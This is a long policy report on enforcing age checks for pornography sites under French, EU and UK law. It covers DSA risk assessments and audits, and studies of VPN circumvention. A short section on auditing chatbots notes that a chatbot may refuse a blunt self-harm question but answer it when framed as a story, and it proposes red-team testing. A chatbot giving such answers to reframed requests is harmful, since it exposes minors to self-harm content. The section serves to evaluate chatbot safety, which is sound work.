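
France strengthened the powers of its regulator, Arcom, with a law in May 2024. A ministerial order in February 2025 extended the duty to check ages to 17 named services based in other EU countries. *Frankreich darf Pornoseiten zu Alterskontrollen zwingen* (Koever, 2026) reports that since June 2025, sites can no longer accept a click as proof of age and must have a third party check users' ages reliably.

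Aylo responded in early June 2025 by closing Pornhub, YouPorn and RedTube to visitors in France and replacing them with a protest message. Within two weeks the Paris administrative court suspended the order because it might conflict with the country-of-origin rule, and Aylo reopened the sites. The government appealed, according to Digital Watch's *France appeals porn site ruling based on EU legal grounds*. In July the Council of State lifted the suspension, and Aylo withdrew again. In June 2026 the Paris court rejected Aylo's own challenges to the French duties, according to *Coup dur pour Pornhub* (Musset, 2026).

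France can fairly claim that its enforcement changed how a service operates, which the Commission cannot yet claim. But the service blocked all visitors from France instead of checking their ages, so its withdrawal does not show whether French age checks work. It does show that a large operator may give up a national market rather than check visitors' ages, at least while it still hopes to win in court.

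### What the Court of Justice decided

The Council of State had referred the Czech companies' case to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning age verification requirement for online pornographic content* dates the start of the EU case to 6 March 2024. The court ruled 27 months later, on 16 June 2026.

The EU court ruled that France can enforce age checks on porn sites, but France lost on an important point, because it cannot apply its general criminal ban directly to a site based in another member state. Most of the press reported a French victory, as in Reuters' *France can enforce porn site age checks, EU court says* (2026). Clubic's *Fin de partie pour Pornhub ! L'Europe valide la vérification de l'âge* (2026) declared the matter closed for good. Lausson (2026) more accurately noted in *Pornhub, Xvideos, xHamster* that the approval came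 with conditions.

The Court first held that the French measures fall under the country-of-origin rule, even though France placed the duty in its criminal code. Baker McKenzie's *CJEU further shapes the country of origin principle* explains that the directive exempts only a closed list of subjects, such as tax, gambling and copyright, and that criminal law is not on it. The Court also declined to create an unwritten exception for children's fundamental rights. A state that wants to act must use the written exception, and the judgment explains how.

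1. The measure must serve a recognised aim. Protecting minors counts, as part of "public policy".
2. It must target a particular service that harms that aim or poses a serious and grave risk to it.
3. It must be proportionate.
4. The state must first ask the service's home country to act, and may go ahead only if the home country does nothing or too little.
5. It must notify the home country and the Commission of its plans.

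In urgent cases a state can act without first taking the last two steps.

The most important requirement is that a measure target a particular service. A law that forbids every site to show pornography to minors is too general to qualify, whatever its aim, but an Arcom notice to a named company can qualify. *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State* (García Vidal, 2026) also distinguishes general legislation from its application to an individual provider. Thomas von Danwitz, the Court's vice-president, summed this up as action "on a case-by-case basis", in a remark quoted by McGrady.

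The Court's position on proportionality helps France considerably. Another EU law, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, already requires video-sharing platforms to protect minors and lists age verification as a suitable measure for the most harmful content. According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), the Court held that a national order to install age checks is proportionate if the provider has not taken the appropriate measures under that directive. A site that had already installed a decent age check would therefore have a better case against a French order for a stricter one than a site that relies on users declaring "I am 18".

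In *Information society services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union left it to the Council of State to verify the conditions and did not itself decide whether France had followed the procedure. Koever points out that the Court also did not examine whether strict age checks are the only effective way to protect children from pornography.

Under the ruling, France can write to the Czech or Cypriot authorities, wait, notify the Commission and then issue an order. This is workable for a few well-known sites but would be laborious for a thousand, some of which could change their name or company during the process. The rule also protects only providers established in the EU or the wider European Economic Area. Baker McKenzie notes that a company in the United States cannot rely on it, so a general French law may in principle bind an American site more easily than a Cypriot one,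 although collecting a fine from the American site could be difficult.

Reuters also reported that, under the judgment, porn sites cannot claim the liability exemption for hosting services if they control what their users upload. The Court addressed this point in a linked case about a driving app that shared the locations of police checks. It held that an operator controls content if its algorithm determines the conditions and order in which users see it. Sousa (2026), in *CJEU*, expects the findings to matter beyond the facts of the two cases, and many porn sites also rank uploaded videos by algorithm. Applying the ruling to these sites would expose them to more liability for what they show, but it would not in itself oblige them to check anyone's age.

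### Does the DSA leave room for national duties?

The companies had relied on the e-Commerce Directive, and the questions put to the Court concerned that law, so the Court did not have to say whether the DSA also blocks national age-check rules. The Commission thinks it does, because it regards age-check duties as already harmonised.

German courts have ruled similarly. German law allows pornography online only where the provider ensures that only adults can access it, which on paper is one of the strictest rules in Europe. Baker McKenzie reports that administrative courts in Düsseldorf and Neustadt refused to apply such prohibitions to providers based elsewhere in the EU, for much the same reason that the Court of Justice later gave. The Düsseldorf court also held that the DSA takes precedence. Member states may still define what content is illegal, but the court reasoned that a rule allowing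 pornography if the site checks age does not make any content illegal and instead regulates the platform, which the DSA already does.

Baker McKenzie concludes that even the French model of individual orders may be inapplicable. The firm advises platform companies, which would welcome that result, but its argument is serious. The best reply is probably that the DSA expressly leaves the Audiovisual Media Services Directive in place, and that the Court of Justice used that directive to find age checks proportionate. A French order could then count as a way of applying existing EU law. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this point.

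If the Commission is right, the large sites are accountable for age checks only to the Commission and their home countries, and the Commission has not yet issued a decision against any of them. National governments would have to give up the tool that has made companies act fastest. If the Commission is wrong, a site could face separate orders from many countries, each with its own technical standard, which the country-of-origin rule was meant to prevent.

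The German cases also suggest that the exception may be hard to use for anything milder than pornography. In another judgment, which is open to appeal, the Düsseldorf court upheld an age-check requirement for pornography but was not persuaded that content which merely "impairs" a minor's development poses a serious and grave risk. Baker McKenzie gives films rated 16 or 18 as an example of such content. Alexandre Humain-Lescop of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, quoted in Courthouse News' *France can demand porn site age checks and limit police alerts*, thinks a strict ban on access to social media could be disproportionate, because children also use it to express themselves and find information. Simeon de Brouwer of the digital rights network EDRi told Koever that a country would have to prove such a ban necessary. The same point applies at least as strongly to a chatbot that a child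 uses for homework.

*How to balance freedom of expression and child protection* (Mohsin, 2026) compares rulings from France, Italy, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, and identifies an emerging consensus among courts, which accept child protection as a weighty aim but expect governments to tailor their measures closely and follow the proper procedure. The French case fits this pattern well. Nobody in it seriously disputed that children should be kept off porn sites, and the argument was almost entirely about who had the power to order which measures.

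### The United Kingdom

The UK has left the EU, so neither the DSA nor the country-of-origin rule binds its regulator, Ofcom. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires sites that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance. Ofcom is less demanding than the Commission about the method, and accepts options such as document checks, credit cards and facial age estimation. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

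Ofcom opened its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) on 16 January 2025, looking first at sites that publish their own pornography. Sites that carry users' uploads, such as Pornhub, had until 25 July 2025 to introduce age checks. Pornhub and many other large sites did so for British visitors around that date, before Ofcom had fined any of them.

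British sites changed because they had an explicit duty, a deadline, and one regulator that could clearly enforce it, not because a regulator had completed a case and imposed a penalty. The EU's duty is to take appropriate and proportionate measures, and the Commission had to argue that this required age verification. This comparison makes the UK look slightly better than it should, because Parliament first passed an age-check law for pornography in 2017 and the government abandoned it two years later without bringing it into force.

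Ofcom's cases have mostly concerned companies that few people have heard of. Six days after the July deadline, it opened investigations into four companies that together ran 34 porn sites. Its early fines were modest:

- In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran a "nudification" site for making fake nude images, £50,000 for having no age checks. The company had already blocked British visitors.
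- In December 2025 it fined AVS Group, which ran 18 porn sites, £1 million for inadequate checks, and another £50,000 for not answering its requests for information.

These figures are the fines Ofcom imposed, which may be more than it has collected. A foreign company that ignores a regulator's letters may well ignore its fines too. Ofcom's stronger option against such a company is to ask a court to order payment firms or advertisers to stop dealing with it, or internet providers to block it.

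Aylo at first complied in the UK, then partly withdrew. From February 2026 it closed Pornhub to British users who had not already verified their age, arguing that the law had pushed people towards sites that ignored it. Ofcom responded that a porn service can either check ages or block access from the UK. On that view withdrawal is compliance, and both France and the UK can count Aylo's departure as a result of enforcement. But withdrawals and working age checks are different results and should be counted separately.

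### Four sites among a million

The companies mainly complain that the Commission is pursuing four sites out of perhaps a million. If only those four have to check ages, users can go elsewhere, and the sites that comply lose business to those that do not. The platforms have a commercial interest in making this argument, but according to Urfi, the Commission also worries that overly strict conditions on the big sites would send adults and minors to smaller, less supervised ones.

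The Commission can reply that the number of sites is a poor measure, since most of the million have hardly any visitors, and that national authorities are dealing with the others. The first point is a good one, but the second would be more convincing if the coordinated action had produced some visible cases. A regulator also has to start somewhere, and it would be odd to excuse the largest sites because the smallest are hard to catch.

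Aylo would prefer to have age checked on the device instead, and in November 2025 it wrote to Apple, Google and Microsoft asking for this. The phone or computer would establish the user's age once, perhaps when a parent sets it up, and then pass a simple signal to every site and app. Adults would not have to prove their age repeatedly, and porn sites would never handle anyone's documents. This would also move most of the cost and blame from porn companies to operating system makers.

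Whether this solves the problem of the million sites depends on whether the site or the device does the blocking. If the device only sends a signal that the site must act on, sites that already ignore the law can ignore the signal too. If the device blocks pornography itself, it can cover sites that no regulator will reach, but someone has to decide what it blocks. A list of known porn sites will always miss new ones, and software that classifies each page will sometimes block sex education or art. Shared tablets and old phones would cause problems either way, as borrowed phones do for the EU's own app.

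Ofcom has not ruled out device checks. Its position has been that nothing stops technology companies from building them, and that they should do so if they can show that the checks are highly effective. In the meantime, the sites must comply with existing law. This seems a fair answer to a company that calls for a better system as a reason not to use the available one.

The Commission's app is something of a compromise, since the proof of age is stored on the phone but each site still has to ask for it. The app has also given the companies a bargaining point. Urfi reports that it will take time to arrive, and that until then Brussels has to encourage porn sites to regulate themselves. The Commission can answer that its guidelines already set out what adult sites should do in the meantime, and that suppliers such as Yoti have sold age checks for years. Pornhub was using such checks in Britain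 in July 2025. Sixteen months later, Urfi reported that minors in the EU could still get in with a single click.

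## Risk assessments and independent audits

Before the Commission examined how the four porn sites protect minors, the DSA already required each site to assess the risks to minors itself and to pay an outside auditor to check its compliance. As a designated service, ChatGPT will go through the same procedure. If the porn sites' assessments and audits failed to expose an age check that anyone can pass with one click, assessors and auditors will probably struggle to evaluate a product whose answers change from one conversation to the next.

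### The yearly cycle in practice

Each year, a designated company assesses its risks, adopts safeguards, pays for an audit and publishes the reports. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which the national coordinators work with the Commission, notes that companies must also publish the extra assessments they make before launching risky new features. The auditor gives an opinion on each duty and usually an overall one. The company then answers the auditor's recommendations point by point. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), for example, has an entry for each article concerned, including two on risk assessment.

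The European Commission opened its case against the adult sites partly on the basis of reports they had sent it in June and December 2024. The public did not see the risk assessments of Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos until July 2025, according to *How Pornographic Platforms Address Gender-Based Violence Under the DSA* (Seck and Klotsonis, 2025).

XNXX had not published an audit by December 2025. This may not have been a breach, because its stricter duties began only in November 2024. Its first audit was probably due about a year later, and it then had three months to publish it.

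### What an audit opinion certifies

The EU's audit rules, available on EUR-Lex, require "reasonable" assurance, which means the auditor has high but not absolute confidence that the audit missed no errors, omissions or misrepresentations. The audit opinion covers whether the company met a legal duty during a past period and does not measure how many minors accessed the service.

Article 28(1) requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, so the auditor must also decide which measures meet that standard. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a warning page is enough.

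Auditors can test compliance with a duty in two ways. Control-based testing examines the company's internal procedures, such as whether staff approve and record every change to the age check. Substantive testing examines the result, for example by visiting the site and trying to get in. A site could do well on control-based testing by carefully maintaining a tick box that does not keep minors out. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which compares the published audits of 23 very large services, found that auditors had no consistent approach to Article 28(1). KPMG sells such audits, so it is not a neutral judge of their quality, but its counts are useful.

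The overall opinion provides very little information. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative. The social network X received no negative opinions on individual duties, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's many open investigations. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, and their auditors gave no overall opinion.

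Auditors often decline to give a conclusion when the Commission is investigating. This is understandable, since an auditor may lack evidence that the Commission has, but it removes a second opinion where one would be most useful. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that, in the first round of audits, nine of 19 services received several "disclaimers of opinion", which auditors issue when they cannot reach a conclusion.

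An auditor that criticizes a company may lose it as a client. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on matters under investigation, including systemic risk, and X then hired a different firm. X's results on individual duties were much better the following year. The company may have improved, but the DSA's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result does not stop a company from replacing a critical auditor.

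### How the sites rated their own risks

*Very large, largely silent* (Rigotti, Döring and Rossoni, 2026) analysed the risk assessments of Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos, which total 217 pages. Each site first rated its "inherent" risks, meaning how likely and severe a harm would be without safeguards. It then factored in its safeguards to reach a lower "residual" risk.

In a hypothetical case, a company whose site admits anyone who clicks "I am over 18" might score the likelihood of minors entering as 5 out of 5 and the harm as 4 out of 5, for an inherent risk of 20 out of 25. It then lists the click, a blurred page and a content warning as safeguards, and lowers the likelihood to 2. The residual risk is now 8, which looks acceptable, but just as many minors get in as before.

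Rigotti and her co-authors found that, in all three assessments, the companies treated the existence of a safeguard as evidence that it worked, without independent verification.

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, revealed the least about its method. It did not disclose who carried out the assessment, what evidence they used or whether they consulted anyone outside the company. It rated every systemic risk as medium or low after taking its safeguards into account. Aylo said those safeguards were broadly adequate, but made a partial exception for minors' access to pornography.

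At Stripchat, the moderation department scored how likely each risk was and the legal department scored its impact. Lawyers naturally think of lawsuits and fines, which may help explain why the company's own exposure features so heavily. Stripchat counted minors who enter under a false identity among its critical risks. It accepted occasional cases of several kinds of illegal content, though not child sexual abuse material, if staff dealt with them promptly and they did not attract significant media attention. Press coverage is a poor measure of harm to children because they rarely contact journalists.

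XVideos had the most structured method, with 12 categories of risk and a register of 74 safeguards. It rated most safeguards as moderately effective and put about 85% of its risks, including those to minors, in the medium band. Putting so many risks in one band doesn't help a company decide which to fix first. XVideos also listed "age-assurance mechanisms" among its protections for minors, although in the Commission's view the site relied on self-declaration.

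### What the auditors concluded

Stripchat was the only one of the 23 services to receive a fully positive result, a better DSA audit result than Google, Apple or Wikipedia received. Pornhub's result was negative. The auditors had not stated an overall opinion for either service, so KPMG inferred both results from the opinions on individual duties. It follows from KPMG's figures that XVideos also received a negative opinion.

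KPMG gives the opinions on the three most relevant duties only as shares of all the services audited:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting minors, Article 28(1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assessing risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reducing risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The 10% for Article 28(1) represents two platforms, which could be Pornhub and XVideos, and the 5% for Article 34(1) represents one. At most one of the three adult sites with a published audit can therefore have received a negative opinion on how it assessed its risks.

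The auditors noticed the weak age checks and, according to KPMG, recommended better age assurance mainly to adult sites and online marketplaces. Stripchat's clean result suggests that the recommendations for adult sites went to Pornhub and XVideos. According to Urfi, neither site had replaced its single-click age check by November 2026.

### The Commission's criticisms

In March 2026 the Commission reached a much harsher provisional view of all four sites, including Stripchat. It criticised them for their weak age checks, for the weight they gave to reputation, and for not using objective and thorough methods to assess the risk to minors.

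The Commission also found, SCL reported, that Stripchat, XVideos and XNXX had misrepresented or ignored their meetings with organisations that specialise in children's rights and age assurance. The DSA's recitals, which explain how to read the law, expect companies to test their assumptions with the people most affected and to involve independent experts where appropriate. Misrepresenting such a meeting is arguably worse than not holding one, because readers of the assessment will assume that the experts agreed with it. The Commission did not make this criticism of Pornhub, but that may not mean Pornhub did better, since Aylo's assessment did not reveal whether the company had consulted anyone.

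The auditors seem to have missed most of this. Their comments on Article 34, as KPMG summarises them, were largely about documentation, such as more formal records of how a company assesses new products, and such records can be complete even when the method is bad. Seck and Klotsonis, of the digital rights group CDT Europe, did spot the problem with reputation in December 2025, three months before the Commission. They needed only the published report to see that Stripchat had assessed risks to itself and not to its users or performers.

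The Commission's guidelines on minors came out too late for auditors to apply them to most of the period they were examining. The next audits should be stricter. KPMG expects the guidelines to become the main benchmark for Article 28 from the 2025–26 audit year. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* suggests that companies could either follow the guidelines or explain why they don't, but adds that it is not yet clear how far auditors will apply them, since they are not binding.

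### The civil-society study

The Digital Intimacy Coalition, a network that includes digital rights activists and sex workers, published its own study of the Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos risk assessments in July 2026. No platform fully met any of the study's nine criteria, according to MLex's *Porn platforms’ risk assessments under EU digital law fall short, report says* (2026). The coalition found that none of the three assessments had a documented or reproducible method. McGrady quotes Carlotta Rigotti, who led the analysis, as saying that the assessments "read like reputation management".

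Rigotti is also the lead author of the journal article on the same three assessments, so neither work independently confirms the other. The article describes its method in more detail. The researchers read the reports in full, sorted relevant passages into four themes (method, risk identification, risk ratings, and safeguards), and compared the platforms on transparency, clarity about risk, attention to sexual rights, and involvement of outsiders.

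Both works take a self-described sex-positive view, which treats the removal of consensual sexual content as a harm alongside sexual abuse. The article expressly leaves child protection aside. Its researchers had different priorities from the Commission's, but they also found opaque methods and little involvement of outsiders.

The platforms did not entirely ignore AI-generated content, contrary to the coalition's claim. Rigotti and colleagues themselves record that XVideos included deepfakes under threats to human dignity, the only risk it rated high, and that Aylo discussed how deepfakes affect viewers.

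### What an auditor can check at the entrance

An auditor of an adult site can answer most of the important questions about minors at the entrance:

- Does every way in, including a direct link to a video, lead to the age check?
- Does the check demand more than the user's word?
- How many minors does it let through, and how many adults does it turn away?
- Can a user who fails simply try again?

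An auditor can test a site that relies on self-declaration with one visit, but other methods need a larger test. For a face scan, the auditor could recruit 17-year-olds, with their parents' consent, and stop each test before any pornography appears. If 299 of them tried and none got through, the auditor could be 95% confident that the check passes fewer than 1% of such teenagers.

The number of checks a site carries out is a much weaker measure. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the UK between July and December 2025. That total shows that companies had installed the checks, but not how many minors got past them.

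An auditor could test a chatbot's age check in the same way. But the chatbot can still give harmful answers to a 15-year-old, whether the check correctly identifies them as a teenager or mistakes them for an adult. The European Board for Digital Services mentions concerns about the effects of chatbots on minors' mental well-being. To assess those effects, an auditor has to examine what the chatbot writes.

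Chatbots are harder to audit for several reasons. A chatbot may refuse a blunt question about self-harm but answer it when the user presents it as part of a story. Its wording is usually partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Its answers may also be safe for the first ten messages of a conversation but harmful after two hundred. The company can also replace the underlying model between audits.

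### A possible audit of a chatbot

An auditor could test a chatbot as follows:

1. Define a failure before testing starts, for example any sexual role-play with a minor, or any answer that encourages self-harm or explains a method.
2. Set up two groups of test accounts, one that the company has identified as belonging to teenagers and one in which a simulated teenager has passed as an adult.
3. Draw up test conversations that resemble real use, varying the topic, language, wording and length. The company's records can show which kinds are common, if the auditor can study them without exposing users' private messages.
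4. Fix the number of conversations in advance. An auditor who keeps adding conversations until the result looks good will understate the failure rate.
5. Run each conversation separately on the version of the chatbot that the public uses, and record the date and version.
6. Have two reviewers judge the answers independently. If software does most of the reviewing, people should check a random sample of what it marked as safe.
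7. Have specialists try to break the safeguards, and report their results separately. They look for the worst cases, so their success rate does not estimate how often ordinary users meet a failure.
8. Repeat the test after every major update.

The definition of a failure should account for how severe the harm is. Seck and Klotsonis criticised Aylo for weighing severe harm to a few victims against a slight effect on many viewers, which lowered the overall rating. A chatbot company that did the same could rate encouragement to self-harm as a small risk because it reaches few users.

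### How many conversations are enough

If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an auditor who sees no failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This bound is approximately 3/*n*.

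With no failures in 3,000 conversations, the bound is therefore about 0.1%. A bound of 1% takes only 299 conversations, but 0.01% takes about 30,000. The auditor also needs a larger sample if some conversations fail:

| Failures found | Upper bound after 3,000 conversations | Conversations needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,290 |
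| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,510 |

Even a bound of 0.1% allows a lot of harm on a popular service. If teenagers had a million conversations of the tested kind each month, up to 1,000 could fail. A teenager who had 200 such conversations in a year would face up to an 18% chance of at least one failure.

The bound also covers only the mix of conversations that the auditor tested. If the 3,000 were spread evenly over the EU's 24 official languages, there would be 125 in each, and the bound for any single language would be about 2.4%. To establish a bound of 0.1% for every combination of two topics, 24 languages and three conversation lengths, the auditor would need about 431,000 conversations. Software can run that many, but reviewing them reliably is much harder. If reviewers overlooked 30% of failures, the 0.1% bound would rise to about 0.14%.

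The conversations must also be independent. Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions 30 times each. If the chatbot responds to each question in much the same way every time, the evidence is closer to that from 100 conversations than from 3,000, and the bound would be nearly 3%.

An even larger error can come from types of conversation that nobody thought to test. Suppose that 1% of teenagers' real conversations are very long romantic role-plays, that the chatbot fails in a fifth of them, and that the auditor's sample contains none. These conversations alone would produce an overall failure rate of 0.2%, twice the bound the auditor reported, and testing more short conversations would not reveal the problem.

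Finally, the audit result applies only to the version tested. A company could pass its audit in June, release a new model in September, and not be audited again until the following June. Unless the company decides that the new model needs its own risk assessment and repeats the tests, the published opinion may describe a model that is no longer in use.

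## VPNs, mirror sites and moves to unchecked sites

Minors have four options when an age check turns them away:

- Circumvention: getting into the checked site anyway, for example through a VPN or with a parent's ID.
- Mirrors: visiting a copy of a blocked site at a new address.
- Displacement: leaving for another site that does not check.
- Giving up.

VPN use, visits to mirror sites and moves to unchecked sites are easy to confuse in traffic figures. A British teenager who reaches Pornhub through a VPN appears to be in another country, so in British data they look the same as someone who gave up. A teenager who moves to a mirror or an unchecked site shows up only if somebody is counting visits to that site. Most traffic data also mix minors with adults. A 40-year-old who refuses to upload a passport and a 15-year-old who has none would each appear as one lost visitor or one new VPN user.

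Nearly all the evidence on how people get around age checks comes from the United States and the United Kingdom. The four sites in the Commission's case still let in anyone who clicks a button, so minors in most of the EU have had few age checks to get around.

### Searches and browsing in the American states

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of evasion, compares Google searches in US states that had passed age-check laws with searches in states that had not. It uses a method called synthetic control, which combines data from states without a law to match the searches in a state with one before the law took effect. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. The researchers registered their hypotheses and preferred model in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result, and their findings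 held up across 3,200 estimates using other reasonable analytical choices.

Over the three months after a law took effect, searches changed as follows, compared with what the model predicted:

| Search term | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub, which complied or withdrew | −51% |
| XVideos, which ignored the laws | +48% |
| VPN | +24% |
| Porn | +4% |

These figures cover adults and minors together, because Google's search data do not give ages. The percentages also can't be offset against each other, because Google scales each term to its own peak. A 48% rise for XVideos may be far fewer searches than a 51% fall for Pornhub. Searches tracked visits fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos. But a person already using a VPN appears to Google to be searching from another place, so the fall for Pornhub is probably overstated. The VPN figure is even harder to interpret,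 because one search can lead to years of use or to none.

Lang and colleagues think people probably looked at less pornography overall, though search data cannot establish this. George S. Ford of the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, ran a similar analysis of searches for "VPN" and "free porn" but considers the laws' effectiveness questionable, partly because minors are especially good at using VPNs. That may be true, but his data don't identify minors either, so they cannot show it. The trade publication Biometric Update argued more broadly in *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* that the paper makes familiar mistakes.

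Browsing records are much better evidence than searches. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used a panel of about 550,000 Americans who let the measurement company Comscore track their computers or phones between 2022 and 2024. Comscore knows which state each device belongs to, so a user who turns on a VPN stays in the data and is still counted in the right state. The researchers compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it had not, before and after each shutdown.

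For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites, they found that:

- about 50 hours had always been on sites that ignored the laws, so nothing changed;
- about 30 hours continued on sites that had complied, which the researchers attribute to VPNs;
- about 10 hours moved from sites that complied to sites that did not;
- about 10 hours stopped.

Almost all the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX. The researchers tracked more than 200,000 other adult sites and found no meaningful move to obscure ones. This is some reassurance that age checks don't send people to the worst sites, but these users had no need for obscure sites because the second and third largest video sites were still open.

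The estimate for VPNs is less reliable than the others. Brown and colleagues could not see whether a device was using one, so they counted all remaining time on compliant sites as circumvention. They acknowledge that this includes people who verified their age honestly, but consider the number unimportant because Pornhub, which let nobody in, accounts for the vast majority of time on compliant sites. Pornhub's share in their own figures is 59%. It accounts for about 14 of the 30 hours attributed to VPNs, so more than half of that time was on other compliant sites, where some users could have passed a check. Some of those sites may also have introduced checks only after the data end, since the researchers classified them partly by testing access in May 2026. The true figure for VPNs could therefore be anywhere from about 14 to 30 hours. This uncertainty does not affect the estimate of 10 hours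 that stopped.

The panel also misses private browsing, and 87% of its devices are desktop computers, while about 92% of Pornhub's American visits come from mobile devices. It measures how people react when a site closes completely, which is a bigger obstacle than an age check that adults can pass.

Most importantly, everyone in the panel is an adult, so the researchers had only indirect evidence about minors, and it was conflicting. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers would be hard to stop. But on desktop computers, viewing fell more in households with children than in those without, which could mean that children using the family computer gave up more easily. Brown and colleagues call the evidence on minors inconclusive, which seems right.

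They also describe a study by Agarwal and others that used website traffic from five states with age-check laws and ten without. It also found that visits shifted to sites that ignored the laws and that total visits fell, but it could not separate minors' visits from adults'.

### British traffic after July 2025

The ten most popular porn sites in the UK, including XVideos, all check ages. British users who want to avoid a check therefore have to look further than Americans did.

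UK traffic to the big adult sites fell sharply from the 25 July deadline, according to the Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*. Briefly's *UK porn traffic down since beginning of age checks* reports that Pornhub's British audience shrank to 7.2 million, 36% below August 2024, while visits to XVideos fell by 27% and to the webcam site Chaturbate by 18%. The number of VPN users rose from 650,000 to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then settled at about 900,000.

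VPNs probably do not explain most of the fall in Pornhub's visitors, since the site lost roughly four million visitors and there were only 250,000 extra VPN users. These figures are too different to show how few people used a VPN to get back in. The VPN figures are for users on a given day, whereas the Pornhub figures appear to be for visitors over a month. Many people also use VPNs for work or for foreign television.

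Ofcom has since looked at the whole market, using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb for about 21,000 adult sites. Between April 2025 and January 2026, total daily visitors fell by roughly a third. That is a large fall, but it does not mean that people watched a third less pornography, for several reasons:

- The estimates miss people who had already switched on a VPN before they started browsing.
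- They count a person once for each site visited. Someone who used to visit five sites and now verifies on only one counts as four lost visitors, even if they watch just as much.
- The list of sites is broad enough to include the lingerie retailer Ann Summers.

Brown and colleagues would have reported a 40% fall in hours, instead of 10%, if their American panel data had left out the time they attribute to VPNs.

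Adults also account for part of the fall. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults said they had watched less pornography since the checks began. Ofcom could not separate the effect on adults from the effect on children.

Ofcom found that some visitors moved to unchecked sites. Of 17 sites that never introduced checks, ten gained visitors, with increases ranging from 8% to 365%. One grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. The largest percentage increases were at sites that started with very little traffic, and total visits to unchecked sites stayed broadly stable. Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (2025) cites an earlier Washington Post analysis of 90 adult sites as proof of mass migration to sites that ignore the law. The migration is real, but Ofcom's later data suggest that "mass"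 is an exaggeration.

The number of sites in the 100 most popular that check ages rose from 41 in August 2025 to 64 in June 2026. However, it has been slipping since January 2026 because unchecked sites are gaining visitors and entering the top 100. About 90% of high-traffic sites check ages, compared with a quarter or less of those with little traffic. Small sites may find checks expensive, and they can also gain visitors by not checking.

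Few sites that check age try to stop visitors from using a VPN to avoid the check. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), which tested 154 adult sites in Europe, found only one that seemed to detect VPNs and two that checked age wherever the visitor appeared to be. A site could prevent this by checking everyone, but it would lose visitors in countries that do not require age checks.

### What British children did

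The most direct evidence on minors is Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026). With permission from the children and their parents, researchers installed tracking software on the devices of 701 British children aged 8 to 14 and recorded the sites each child visited over 28 days. The fieldwork ran from October 2025 to March 2026, after the checks had begun.

Of these children, 54, or 8%, opened at least one porn site during the month. The share rose from 5% of 8- and 9-year-olds to 13% of 13- and 14-year-olds. About half of the 54 visited only sites with age checks. The rest, 4% of the panel, visited at least one site without them, where they most likely saw pornography. Given the sample size, the 8% could be off by about two percentage points either way.

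Some of these children were clearly trying one site after another. They visited 257 porn sites between them, of which 118 checked ages, 18 blocked British visitors and 121 were open to anyone. One 14-year-old boy visited 21 porn sites in one evening, going back and forth between them and Google.

Search engines made unchecked sites easier to find. Most of the children who visited porn sites had arrived from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom tested general searches for pornography in May 2026, a third of Google's first-page results led to sites with neither an age check nor a block on British visitors. In a similar test in June, the figure for Bing was 54%, though the methods differed. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

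Ofcom argues that the checks often worked, mainly because the visits were so short. The median visit lasted five seconds, and 65% lasted less than ten. A child who opens a site, meets an age check and leaves would produce exactly this pattern. But so did children on sites that had no check at all:

| Site | Where the check appears | Visits under 10 seconds | Visits over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
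| Pornhub | Before any content | 41% | 15% |
| XVideos | After a page of images | 38% | 6% |
| Stripchat | After blurred images | 67% | 0% |
| Unchecked site A | Nowhere | 58% | 4% |
| Unchecked site B | Nowhere | 75% | 2% |

Short visits are therefore weak evidence that a check stopped anyone. Some may be pop-up advertisements, which Ofcom suggests may partly explain Stripchat's figures. Pornhub's longer visits are also puzzling, since a child who fails its check should see nothing else. There were only about ten of these visits, and the children could have got in or been viewing the non-pornographic material that Pornhub added to its landing page in February 2026.

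The comparison over time is more persuasive but covers only five children, who visited porn sites both in this study and in an earlier round, before Pornhub checked ages. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more porn sites than before. One boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub alone in the first round. In the second, he spent an hour on 25 sites, including 25 minutes on a single site with no age check. The check kept him off Pornhub, but he may have seen as much pornography as before.

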